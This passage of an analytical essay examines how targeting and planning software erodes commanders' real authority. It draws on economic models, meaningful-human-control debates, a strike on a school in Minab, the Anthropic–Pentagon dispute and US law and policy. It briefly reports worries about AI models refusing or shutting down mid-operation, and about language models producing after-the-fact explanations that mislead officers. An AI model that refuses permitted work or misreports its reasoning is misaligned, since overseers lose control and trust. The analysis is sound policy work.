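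The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a commander has an hour per shift to check proposals, and each check takes ten minutes. If ten matters come up, the commander can investigate six, so E is 0.6. If sixty come up, the commander can still investigate only six, and E falls to 0.1. If e is 0.9, the subordinate's probability of having real authority rises from 0.36 to 0.81, although nobody's formal rights have changed. The commander personally decides six matters both times, while the subordinate in effect decides about four in the first case and about 49 in the second.

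How much harm this shift does depends on how well the two sides' preferences match. Aghion and Tirole measure the match with two numbers between 0 and 1. α is the share of the superior's best possible benefit that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project, and β is the share of the subordinate's best possible benefit that the subordinate can expect from the superior's favourite. Leaving aside the effort of checking, the superior can expect E + (1 − E)eα of the best possible benefit.

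| | E = 0.6 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commander chooses | 60% | 10% |
| Subordinate in effect chooses | 36% | 81% |
| Nothing happens | 4% | 9% |
| Commander's expected benefit if α = 0.9 | 92% | 83% |
| Commander's expected benefit if α = 0.3 | 71% | 34% |

A commander who checks a subordinate less loses little if their aims are nearly the same, but loses about half the benefit if their aims differ.

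The model also explains why sensible people stop checking. The gain from being informed is proportional to 1 − αe. If α is 0.9 and a better subordinate raises e from 0.5 to 0.9, that factor falls from 0.55 to 0.19, so the superior has much less reason to investigate. In a version of the model with a deadline, a superior with less time also investigates less thoroughly, and may not investigate at all if α is high enough. Aghion and Tirole add that company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. A commander who first hears of a target when the request for approval arrives is in much the same position.

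### Where software differs from a subordinate

A planning program has no personal stake, such as a career, in whether a commander accepts its plan. Its objective comes from the people who chose what the score counts. α still makes sense, because the commander may care about something the score omits, but β has no clear meaning unless it refers to those people or to the company that sells the program. A commander who trusts the program is trusting that a formula written earlier for the cases its designers had in mind fits the commander's current purpose.

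One of the model's arguments for a hands-off superior doesn't carry over to software. A human subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to work hard on a proposal, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm keeps its managers somewhat overloaded. A program searches just as thoroughly no matter how often officers overrule it. Militaries therefore have less reason to accept a low E with software than with a human staff.

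Software can also raise E by gathering in seconds information that used to take an analyst all day, or lower it by producing more proposals than anyone can check. In the model, the superior and the subordinate investigate separately, but a commander and a targeting program may both rely on the same database. If a record in it is wrong, the commander's check can repeat the program's mistake.

The model leaves out a further problem with omitting plans. Its uninformed superiors know they are uninformed, but a commander who has carefully studied every plan on a list has good reason to feel informed, even if the best plan isn't there. Suppose the commander studies the list properly 60 percent of the time and the best plan is on it half the time. If the two are independent, the commander makes a fully informed choice in 30 percent of cases. In another 30 percent, the commander feels just as well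 informed, but the best plan isn't on the list.

The model also understates what an uninformed superior can do. It assumes that the subordinate's proposal is never worse for the superior than doing nothing, so the uninformed superior always accepts. But a strike on the wrong building is far worse than no strike. Aghion and Tirole show in a footnote that when some plausible projects are harmful, an uninformed superior can still use formal authority by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that rules those projects out. This works only if the superior can verify the evidence. A recent satellite image showing the fence and separate entrance of the building in Minab was evidence of this kind, and a commander could have demanded it without knowing what other targets were available.

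### Who writes the menu

Someone who understands every option on a list can still lose control if another person writes the list. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, criticised political scientists for studying power only where people made decisions. They used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. A study of the strikes that commanders approved or rejected would have the same weakness, because it would leave out every option that never reached them.

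Their definition of power fits software less well. For them, A has power over B only if the two disagree and B gives way because B fears a penalty. A ranking program threatens nobody, and the commander may not know there was anything to disagree about.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains more exactly how a menu can steer someone who chooses freely. In its model, an official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent, puts a single figure to a vote. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. Voters can't hold out for a better offer, because only the official can make one. The worse the fallback is for them, the larger the budget they will accept.

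The same reasoning applies to a single commander. Suppose the commander thinks 40 strikes would be ideal and dislikes going over as much as going under. The staff section that writes the plan wants as many strikes as possible. If rejecting the plan means no strikes, the commander will accept up to 80, because 80 is as far from 40 as zero is. If rejection means a standing plan of 30 strikes goes ahead, the limit is 50.

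More options do not necessarily help. If the section offers plans with 80, 90 and 100 strikes, and the commander compares them and picks 80, the result is the same as if the section had offered only that plan. Adding a plan with 45 strikes would change the result much more.

Real headquarters differ from this example in ways that mostly help the commander. Romer and Rosenthal's official knows what voters will accept and makes only one offer, while a commander with time to spare can send a plan back. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) found that in legislatures, where different majorities can pass different proposals, an agenda setter who can make repeated proposals gets their favourite outcome whatever the starting point. This result is less worrying for a single commander, who has to approve every step and can refuse any that makes things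 worse.

Software that adds points for each target destroyed can produce a set of options weighted toward strikes, even though it has no preference for them. If engineers train the program on past approvals, it may also learn roughly how much the commander will accept.

The fallback if a commander rejects every option deserves as much attention as the options themselves. For the aircraft low on fuel, the fallback was to go home with nothing done. If another aircraft could have kept watching the area, refusing the highlighted building would have meant giving up much less. An adversary can make the fallback look worse by faking preparations for an attack, so that waiting seems fatal. A commander may then accept a plan that would otherwise have looked excessive.

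Approval rates reveal little about whether the commander still decides. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates censor themselves when they expect a refusal. Bachrach and Baratz similarly argue that if a president sends Congress only bills it is likely to pass, and Congress passes them all, this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. If a commander approves 98 percent of a program's recommendations, the program may in effect be making the decisions, or engineers may have tuned it closely to what the commander wants.

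### Tests of meaningful human control

In the debate on autonomous weapons, the campaign group Article 36 used the phrase "meaningful human control" for the principle that humans should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) found that policymakers and engineers still lacked a detailed account of what it meant.

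There are two rival tests of whether a commander still decides. The first requires a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The second, proposed by the scholar Roorda, requires only that commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures when they plan to use a weapon, even if no person takes part in the final attack. A commander whose software highlights only one building easily passes the first test, because the strike can't go ahead without the commander's approval. The commander might also pass the second if the procedures don't cover targets the software left out.

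Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or options to influence what happens. They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and moral reasons, and would behave differently if they were different. Part of this idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. For example, a method for checking whether children are at a target should report them if they are there and not report them if they aren't. A method can give the right answers for a while and still fail this test. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures.

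Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know the system's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the system, nobody meets both requirements.

Software that highlights a single building can still pass the tracking test. The test depends on what the software would have done in other circumstances, for example whether it would have highlighted the building next door if the fighters had been there, or withdrawn its recommendation if a family had been inside. The commander can't tell this from the screen, but the developers might be able to find out by running the system on altered data.

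The record of the building in Minab clearly fails the tracking condition, because it listed a naval facility whether or not children were there. The tracing condition is harder to judge. If, as CNN's sources say, senior officers read the warnings that the intelligence was old and still approved the target, at least one person may have understood enough to meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such cases to a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

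The drunk driver example also suggests that a commander should investigate a system before needing to rely on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot can't examine a collision-avoidance system in the seconds before a crash, but can ask about it before the flight, and its designers should make such questions easy to answer. A commander could ask, weeks before an operation, what the software removes and at what threshold. This is more realistic than expecting someone to notice a missing option while aircraft are running out of fuel.

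Their account is a weak protection for commanders in particular, because tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but these can be the reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers instead of the person using it. A targeting program that applies its designers' priorities could therefore count as under meaningful human control while the commander controls very little.

Hepworth and colleagues criticise the concept for the opposite reason. They think it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They also note that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. They prefer "meaningful human command", which builds on the Western tradition of mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to decide how to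 achieve it.

Under mission command, commanders deliberately hand some choices down. A general who lets a captain choose the route hasn't lost control of anything important. When software filters the options for a decision the commander has kept, however, the commander may have delegated part of that decision without knowing it. Mission command also depends on subordinates understanding the leader's intent, which is difficult to put into software.

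### The comparison with human staffs

Human staffs have always filtered what commanders see, often badly and usually without a record. They drop some plans during screening, offer two or three others, and have sometimes reported inflated body counts to their superiors. Aghion and Tirole observed nearly 30 years ago that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. If a commander who relies on filtered options doesn't really decide, then perhaps no commander of a large force has ever really decided.

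Subordinates may also withhold information because they favour a project that helps their career or takes less effort to carry out. In the model, a subordinate only shares information that would help the superior investigate if β is greater than e. A well-informed subordinate with e at 0.9 would therefore keep quiet unless the superior's favourite project gave them more than 90 percent of what they could get from their own. Software has no such motive. It can also examine footage that human staffs left unwatched and produce valid plans for problems that tired officers fail to solve, so a commander with good software may see more than any predecessor did.

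Much of this is right. The gap between formal and real authority existed before software, and a fair test of a new system should compare it with the staff it replaces, not with an imaginary commander who sees everything. But staff and software filters still differ in ways that affect control.

Scale is the least decisive difference between filtering by a program and filtering by a staff. The program may discard a larger share of plans, but this matters only if some of the discarded plans are better than those it keeps. More seriously, scale makes new decisions possible. For most of the people Lavender marked, there was no careful human review for the software to replace.

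Speed works in a similar way. A commander who checks six proposals per shift still checks six when the software supplies sixty. Nothing is lost if the other fifty-four concern matters that would have gone unexamined without the software. But if they are strikes that would never otherwise have happened, the force now carries out dozens of actions in the commander's name that the commander hasn't checked. A military can avoid this by limiting approvals to the number its officers can check, but it then gives up much of the speed the software provides.

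Uniformity is a clearer disadvantage, because headquarters that use the same program or language model can't give each other an independent second opinion.

The remaining difference between staff and software is how a commander can question the filtering. A staff officer can explain what the team discarded and why, and can admit to unrecorded doubts about a target, but may also lie or forget. With software, an analyst can change one fact, rerun the program and see whether the answer changes, which is not possible with a person. Someone still has to keep the discarded options and give the headquarters access to them. A language model's explanation after the event is not a substitute, because it is new text that may not describe how the model reached its recommendation.

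The commander may keep more control when software filters the options or when staff officers do, depending on the system and the staff. None of the published experiments on planning software measured how often each drops the option the commander would have preferred, and neither side can settle the argument without that figure.

### Where real authority goes

Commanders can lose real authority over a particular strike without programmers or anyone else gaining all of it. In the economists' model, a subordinate with real authority knows the options and picks one. An engineer who set the program's weight on lost aircraft two years ago has influenced every plan it has produced since, but knows nothing about the building being considered tonight and does not pick the plan for striking it.

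Mid-level officers who set thresholds, connect data sources or choose how many results a screen displays are often best placed to take over control that the commander loses, because they know both the software and the current operation. The officers who moved Lavender's threshold changed who could become a target without having to sign an order to bomb a particular person. Their superiors also had authority, because they demanded more targets. Senior leaders who decide how many targets they want and how quickly may have more control over a campaign than the commander who approves each strike.

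*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes five ways a vendor can influence military choices without any command authority. The vendor can build refusals and restrictions into a model, change the model's behaviour in an update, or threaten to withdraw access. It can also leave officers unable to reconstruct why the model suppressed an answer. Over time, officers may get used to what the product does well and stop asking for anything else.

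### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 made vendor influence a public conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. The deadline was the day before the war with Iran began.

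On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Courts have disagreed over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can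 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

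Both sides have a serious argument about control. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A commander who has planned around a tool loses options if it stops working during an operation. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. If Anthropic is right about reliability, giving autonomous weapons more decisions would also reduce the commander's control.

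A written prohibition differs from the filters that cause omissions because officers can read it and plan to use something else. A hidden change to the model would threaten a commander's real authority much more, and this was the danger the majority had in mind. However, the passages that reporters quoted describe a risk, not a failure by Claude during an operation.

The dispute also shows how much each side depends on the other. The Pentagon could order a supplier removed, and according to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for the removal, which suggests that Claude was hard to replace quickly.

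The two prohibited uses concern what the military may do with Claude, not how Claude summarises a report or which recommendation it puts first. An "any lawful use" clause would therefore settle who sets the outer limits on use, but it wouldn't change how the model's training influences those everyday summaries and recommendations.

### State control and replaceable models

Wei and Shu argue that states should be able to replace any supplier's model without losing control of their own policies. Models would produce analysis, while state-owned software would assign each task to a model, apply restrictions, send difficult cases to senior people and keep records. The state would decide when to install an update and could return to an earlier version. Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument without experiments, and they are promoting their own proprietary framework.

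The proposal would help with sudden withdrawals and unwanted updates, and would give officers records that a supplier might otherwise keep to itself. But the state-owned layer would be another filter, and the officials who wrote its rules would gain some of the influence the vendor lost. Even if the state owned all the code, the system could still show the commander only one highlighted building. The proposal would also remove a limit set by someone outside the government. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how much one trusts the government to limit itself.

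Replacing a model is also harder than connecting a new one to the same screen. Models differ in the advice they give, so a headquarters that switched suppliers could receive noticeably different recommendations even if its rules, staff and commander stayed the same.

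## What law and policy require of the person who approves

The law of armed conflict places duties on people and states, not on software. Most of those duties depend on what a commander knew, checked and chose. Software that determines what a commander can know therefore affects what the law can fairly require of that commander.

### The duties of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

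Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". As Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out, those words require an up-to-date assessment, so a building isn't a lawful target just because it was once a barracks. If in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

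This presumption helps only if someone has doubts. When a language model shortens "may still be in military use" to "in military use", an officer who reads the summary has no reason to apply the presumption.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Even if a commander has correctly identified an enemy headquarters, the rule may forbid attacking it.

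Precautions are the steps that Article 57 of the Protocol requires of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The table simplifies the wording and shows how a filter could interfere with each precaution.

| Duty under Article 57 | How a filter could get in the way |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | The target record lacks evidence that a building has changed use |
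| Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | The program never proposes a smaller weapon or a later strike |
| Refrain from an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | The estimate leaves out people whom no sensor detected |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm would be excessive | New images rank too low for anyone to see them in time |
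| If several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one least dangerous to civilians | The screen shows only one target |

The last duty applies "when a choice is possible", and the United States has stressed that it is therefore not absolute. If "possible" refers to what the commander saw, a system that shows only one target removes the duty. If it refers to what the force could have found with reasonable effort, the people who set up the display may have caused a breach. The second reading fits the purpose of the article better, because under the first a military could escape the duty by buying software that shows fewer options.

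The law covers only part of what a filter can omit. The relevant rules protect civilians, so they matter when a school looks like a barracks or nobody proposes a less harmful plan. A commander who never hears about an enemy headquarters or misses a quicker way to win may have made a serious mistake but hasn't broken these rules.

### The reasonable commander

Commanders always work with incomplete information. The law allows for this by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. In a well-known early case, the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he believed Soviet troops were about to pursue his army. They weren't, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction because the danger had looked real to him.

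Later versions of the standard focus more on how the commander used the evidence. In its 2003 Galić judgment, on attacks against civilians in Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available" could have expected. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on their assessment of the information "from all sources" reasonably available to them.

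A reasonable mistake may excuse a commander, although lawyers disagree on how. Just Security treats an attack directed at a civilian building as a violation on its face, but notes that the United States asks whether the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful.

Software makes it harder to say what "available" means. The 2019 note about the school in Minab was available to the US military, because an analyst had entered it in a digital tool, but not to an officer looking at the target record. If the legal test covers only what reached the commander's screen, a filter that removes more information leaves people accountable for less, and militaries would have a reason to prefer software that never displays doubts.

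### Whether a commander must look behind the filter

In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after its planners mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor wrote the following year that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about possible targets. The duty to verify therefore begins before any particular target appears, and a commander who relies on a badly built filter can fail to meet that duty without seeing anything suspicious.

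The same committee thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for the embassy strike, because another agency had given them wrong information. A breach of the duty to verify therefore does not by itself make the person who approved the strike guilty of a crime.

Minab is close to the clearest case of a breach. The target was a fixed building, satellite images showed the fence, and, if CNN's sources are right, the database carried warnings about old intelligence. Just Security's analysis doesn't take those warnings into account, but still finds such old data hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible". It treats the failure to verify as a violation separate from the strike on a civilian building.

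Many states understand "feasible" precautions to mean those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a commander whose aircraft are running out of fuel is harder to fault for not questioning a ranking at that moment. But someone could have checked the program's error rates before the operation.

Wolf's reading of Article 57 supports this. Before a system classifies anyone, people decide which groups are lawful targets, choose a method for sorting individuals, and select the features it will use. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies to each of these decisions as well as to the officer's review of the result. On this view, choosing a feature or a threshold is part of verifying a target, even if the person choosing it never learns the target's name.

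A reasonable commander can't examine everything a system discards. The law could more sensibly require the commander to know which kinds of civilians the system tends to misidentify and to follow up any warning the system gives. This is an inference from law written without AI in mind, and a court might give more weight to the pressure of combat.

### Judgment and calculation

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may come to accept probabilities in place of legal assessments, which would reduce protection for civilians. The international lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo make the related argument that proportionality compares unlike things, such as the military value of a bridge and the lives of people nearby, and that no formula can determine how to weigh one against the other. Dorsey also counts displacement, lost livelihoods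 and mental injury as harm, which an estimate of deaths leaves out.

Dorsey and Bo worry that attackers will use such estimates to justify harm they should have tried to avoid. Suppose a program marks a strike as acceptable if the estimated civilian deaths are below ten. It estimates nine deaths for a strike at noon and none for the same strike at midnight, so it marks both as acceptable. If the target will still be there at midnight and waiting brings no military disadvantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to wait. An officer who sees only the noon strike, marked as acceptable, would not know that a midnight strike was expected to kill no civilians.

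The argument is stronger against fixed cutoffs than against estimates. An attacker has to form some expectation of the harm before deciding whether it would be excessive. Investigators can also compare a written estimate of nine deaths with the actual number, which they can't do with an officer's unrecorded impression.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, holds that software may support human decisions on the use of force but must not replace the legal judgment those decisions require. In its commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC treats proportionality as a matter of common sense and good faith, and leaves the commander a fairly broad margin of judgment. Courts and governments take the ICRC's views seriously but aren't bound by them.

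Supporters of decision-support software argue that it can help attackers obey the law. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, expects AI to enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The order gives no evidence for this, but the claim is plausible for checks that people skip because they are tedious. A program could compare a whole target list with public maps overnight, or show the expected civilian harm from each available weapon.

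Such tools would also raise the legal standard, because what is feasible depends partly on the means a force has. A commander who can check a thousand sites against recent images in an hour has less excuse for not doing it, so some mistakes that used to be excusable could become unlawful.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy adds its own rules, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. People often describe the directive as requiring a human to approve every strike. A defense official gave that impression in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

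The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how the Pentagon may approve such a weapon. Under these rules, human judgment may consist of deciding to activate the weapon in a certain area for a certain time.

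Senior officials must approve some types of autonomous weapon, but they do not review individual strikes under this process. Three of them review a weapon before formal development, and three review it again before it enters service. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by destroying incoming weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

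The directive barely applies to the software that shapes a commander's options. It excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which is most naturally read to include planning programs and intelligence platforms such as Maven. Yet its glossary describes some of the same tasks in semi-autonomous weapons, which may point out potential targets and prioritise selected ones, provided an operator keeps control over which to engage. The directive therefore covers ranking done by a weapon itself, but probably not the same ranking shown on a headquarters screen.

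Some of the directive's requirements would be useful in a headquarters. Relevant personnel must be able to audit a weapon's technologies and data sources, and testers must try the weapon against realistic enemy countermeasures. But the directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or things that commanders didn't intend to target. This definition doesn't cover omitted information well, because a commander who lacks a crucial fact may hit the intended building even though it should never have been a target.

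The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the directive also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes abroad.

### The ordered rewrite and the bills in Congress

A White House order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and required annual reviews. The updated directive must respect the chain of command and "operational authorities". The order does not define human judgment or address what a commander must be able to see.

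A week later, Democratic Senator Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would manage the risks if the rewrite sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point study who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought it could be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

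A directive is much easier to change than a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the Pentagon can change one without a vote in Congress. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) says the executive branch can also waive or reinterpret a directive.

In June, the House and Senate armed services committees put rules on military AI into their drafts of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate's version as more detailed. The Senate draft would require human supervision of the systems it covers, a way to stop them, and records of their target-selection data and logic. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The records could help investigators work out why a system chose a target, but they would show what it left out only if they included the candidates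 it rejected.

The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon but addresses filtering more explicitly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, including software for operational planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap another way, by treating the AI-enabled chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

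A separate House bill from July concerns only the final decision. It would require meaningful human oversight, or a human decision-maker in the loop, for any intentionally lethal strike by an AI-enabled weapon, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A commander who approved the only building shown on the screen would probably meet that requirement.

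Committee drafts and newly introduced bills don't bind anyone, and Liang wrote in the summer that the Senate rules faced an uncertain path. Hearings don't oblige the Pentagon to change its practice either. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They appear to have been speaking at the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can investigate but can't write legislation.

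### International commitments

International talks have produced even fewer rules that a commander must obey. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024, but such resolutions are recommendations to states. Further UN exchanges were scheduled for June 2026, and Human Rights Watch urged governments to use them to clarify existing law and identify where they need new rules. REAIM, a series of government summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, produces voluntary commitments.

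In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting, but it is a political statement, not a treaty. The statement also doesn't cover conventional strikes or the software that supplies a leader's options.

### Who answers for an omitted fact

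If an inquiry finds that a fact such as the 2019 note existed but never reached the approving commander, the commander is the most visible person to blame but is unlikely to be guilty of a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires an attacker to have intentionally directed an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Just Security concludes that a mistake based on old data falls well short of this standard. The United States isn't a party to the treaty, though many of its allies are.

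The statute also makes military commanders responsible for crimes they should have known their forces were committing. Just Security applies a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, which the statute reserves for civilian superiors. The error probably doesn't matter here, because a commander can't be responsible for a subordinate's crime if no subordinate had the intent the crime requires.

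A more realistic charge under American military law is dereliction of duty, which Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes even when the officer was only negligent. Prosecutors would have to show that the officer had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it. The reported warnings at Minab would strengthen such a case, though the defence could answer that formal target vetting was optional and that the warnings didn't mention a school. An officer who received no warning would have a better defence, so failures are hardest to punish when warnings were left out entirely.

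The analyst who noticed the change at Minab recorded it. An analyst who noticed such a change and told nobody might be derelict in their duty, but Article 92 covers only people subject to military law, and civilian employees of an intelligence agency normally are not. The agency could still discipline them. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

The Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for the target database, but Just Security argues that targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander also share the duty to verify. Sharing the duty should provide several chances to catch a mistake, but it also lets each of them assume that another has checked. A lawyer who reviews a target using the same outdated record will probably repeat the error.

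A developer is further removed, since writing software years earlier is not obviously planning or deciding on an attack. Civil claims in American courts would also face a defence that the Supreme Court recognised in 1988. A contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about but the government didn't. A company that knew its program dropped certain evidence and didn't tell the government could lose this protection. Even then, foreign victims of a wartime strike would face other obstacles.

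In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under a rule dating from the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces. Its intelligence agencies are also part of the state, so it doesn't matter which office held the missing fact. States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and Just Security notes that US military rules impose the same duty.

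Enforcing this responsibility is much harder. The United States paid China $28 million for damage to the Chinese embassy in a negotiated settlement. The families in Minab depend on governments to press their case, and the United States controls the evidence and the unpublished inquiry.

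## Ways to keep alternatives in view

An inquiry after a strike can work out who should have passed on a missing fact, but the commander needed that fact beforehand. Militaries can change how they keep records, rank items, write plans and review targets so that fewer facts and options are lost before they reach the commander. Few published studies have tested these safeguards in working headquarters, so the case for them rests mostly on arithmetic, experiments in other fields and failures they might have prevented.

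### Old records and unconnected data

If a target's record is old, a warning leaves a hurried officer to decide whether to stop. Commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings before the Minab strike. A block would keep the target off the strike list until someone rechecked it or a named senior officer overrode the block and recorded the reason.

Software that blocks targets with old records should count a record's age from the newest evidence of how people use the site, rather than from the last review. If each review of the building in Minab had reset its record's age, such a block would have let the target through.

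Suppose 2 percent of buildings change use each year. About 180 of every 1,000 ten-year-old records would then list the wrong use, compared with about 20 of every 1,000 one-year-old records. A one-year limit on the age of records would prevent most of these mistakes, but officers might trust the remaining wrong records more because they had passed the check.

The main drawback is the time that updates take. Officials couldn't finish updating thousands of targets before the Iran war, so a strict block on targets that hadn't been updated would have kept many lawful ones off the list when the campaign began. Under that pressure, commanders might approve overrides in bulk, which would reduce the block to another warning. A command could reduce the problem by setting a shorter time limit for buildings in towns than for an isolated radar station, and by publishing override counts within the force.

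Officers also need to see where a claim came from. Wei and Shu propose that software label each item, as it enters the system, with its origin, the reliability of its source and any uncertainty. Three reports that a building is a barracks look convincing on a map, but much less convincing if the screen shows that all three copied one entry from 2013.

The label should link to the original image or document, because a language model's explanation can mislead. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that these models make up justifications that fit what users expect. It cites research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Links add clutter, and secrecy rules may stop an allied officer from opening the source, but the screen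 could still show that officer the source's age and whether independent evidence supports it.

Checking records against independent data can reveal errors that a record's age doesn't. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings. Software can do part of this work. Suppose a list of 1,000 sites includes ten schools, and a comparison with a public map flags seven of them and, by mistake, 30 other sites. At four hours per site, analysts would need 148 hours to examine the 37 flagged sites and 4,000 hours to examine the whole list. The comparison would miss three schools, so it is better for deciding what to check first than for clearing the rest.

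Central Command's changes to Maven after Minab include flags of this kind, but Maven still can't correct the official databases, according to The Yeshiva World. Someone has to correct them directly, or the same error can return through another program.

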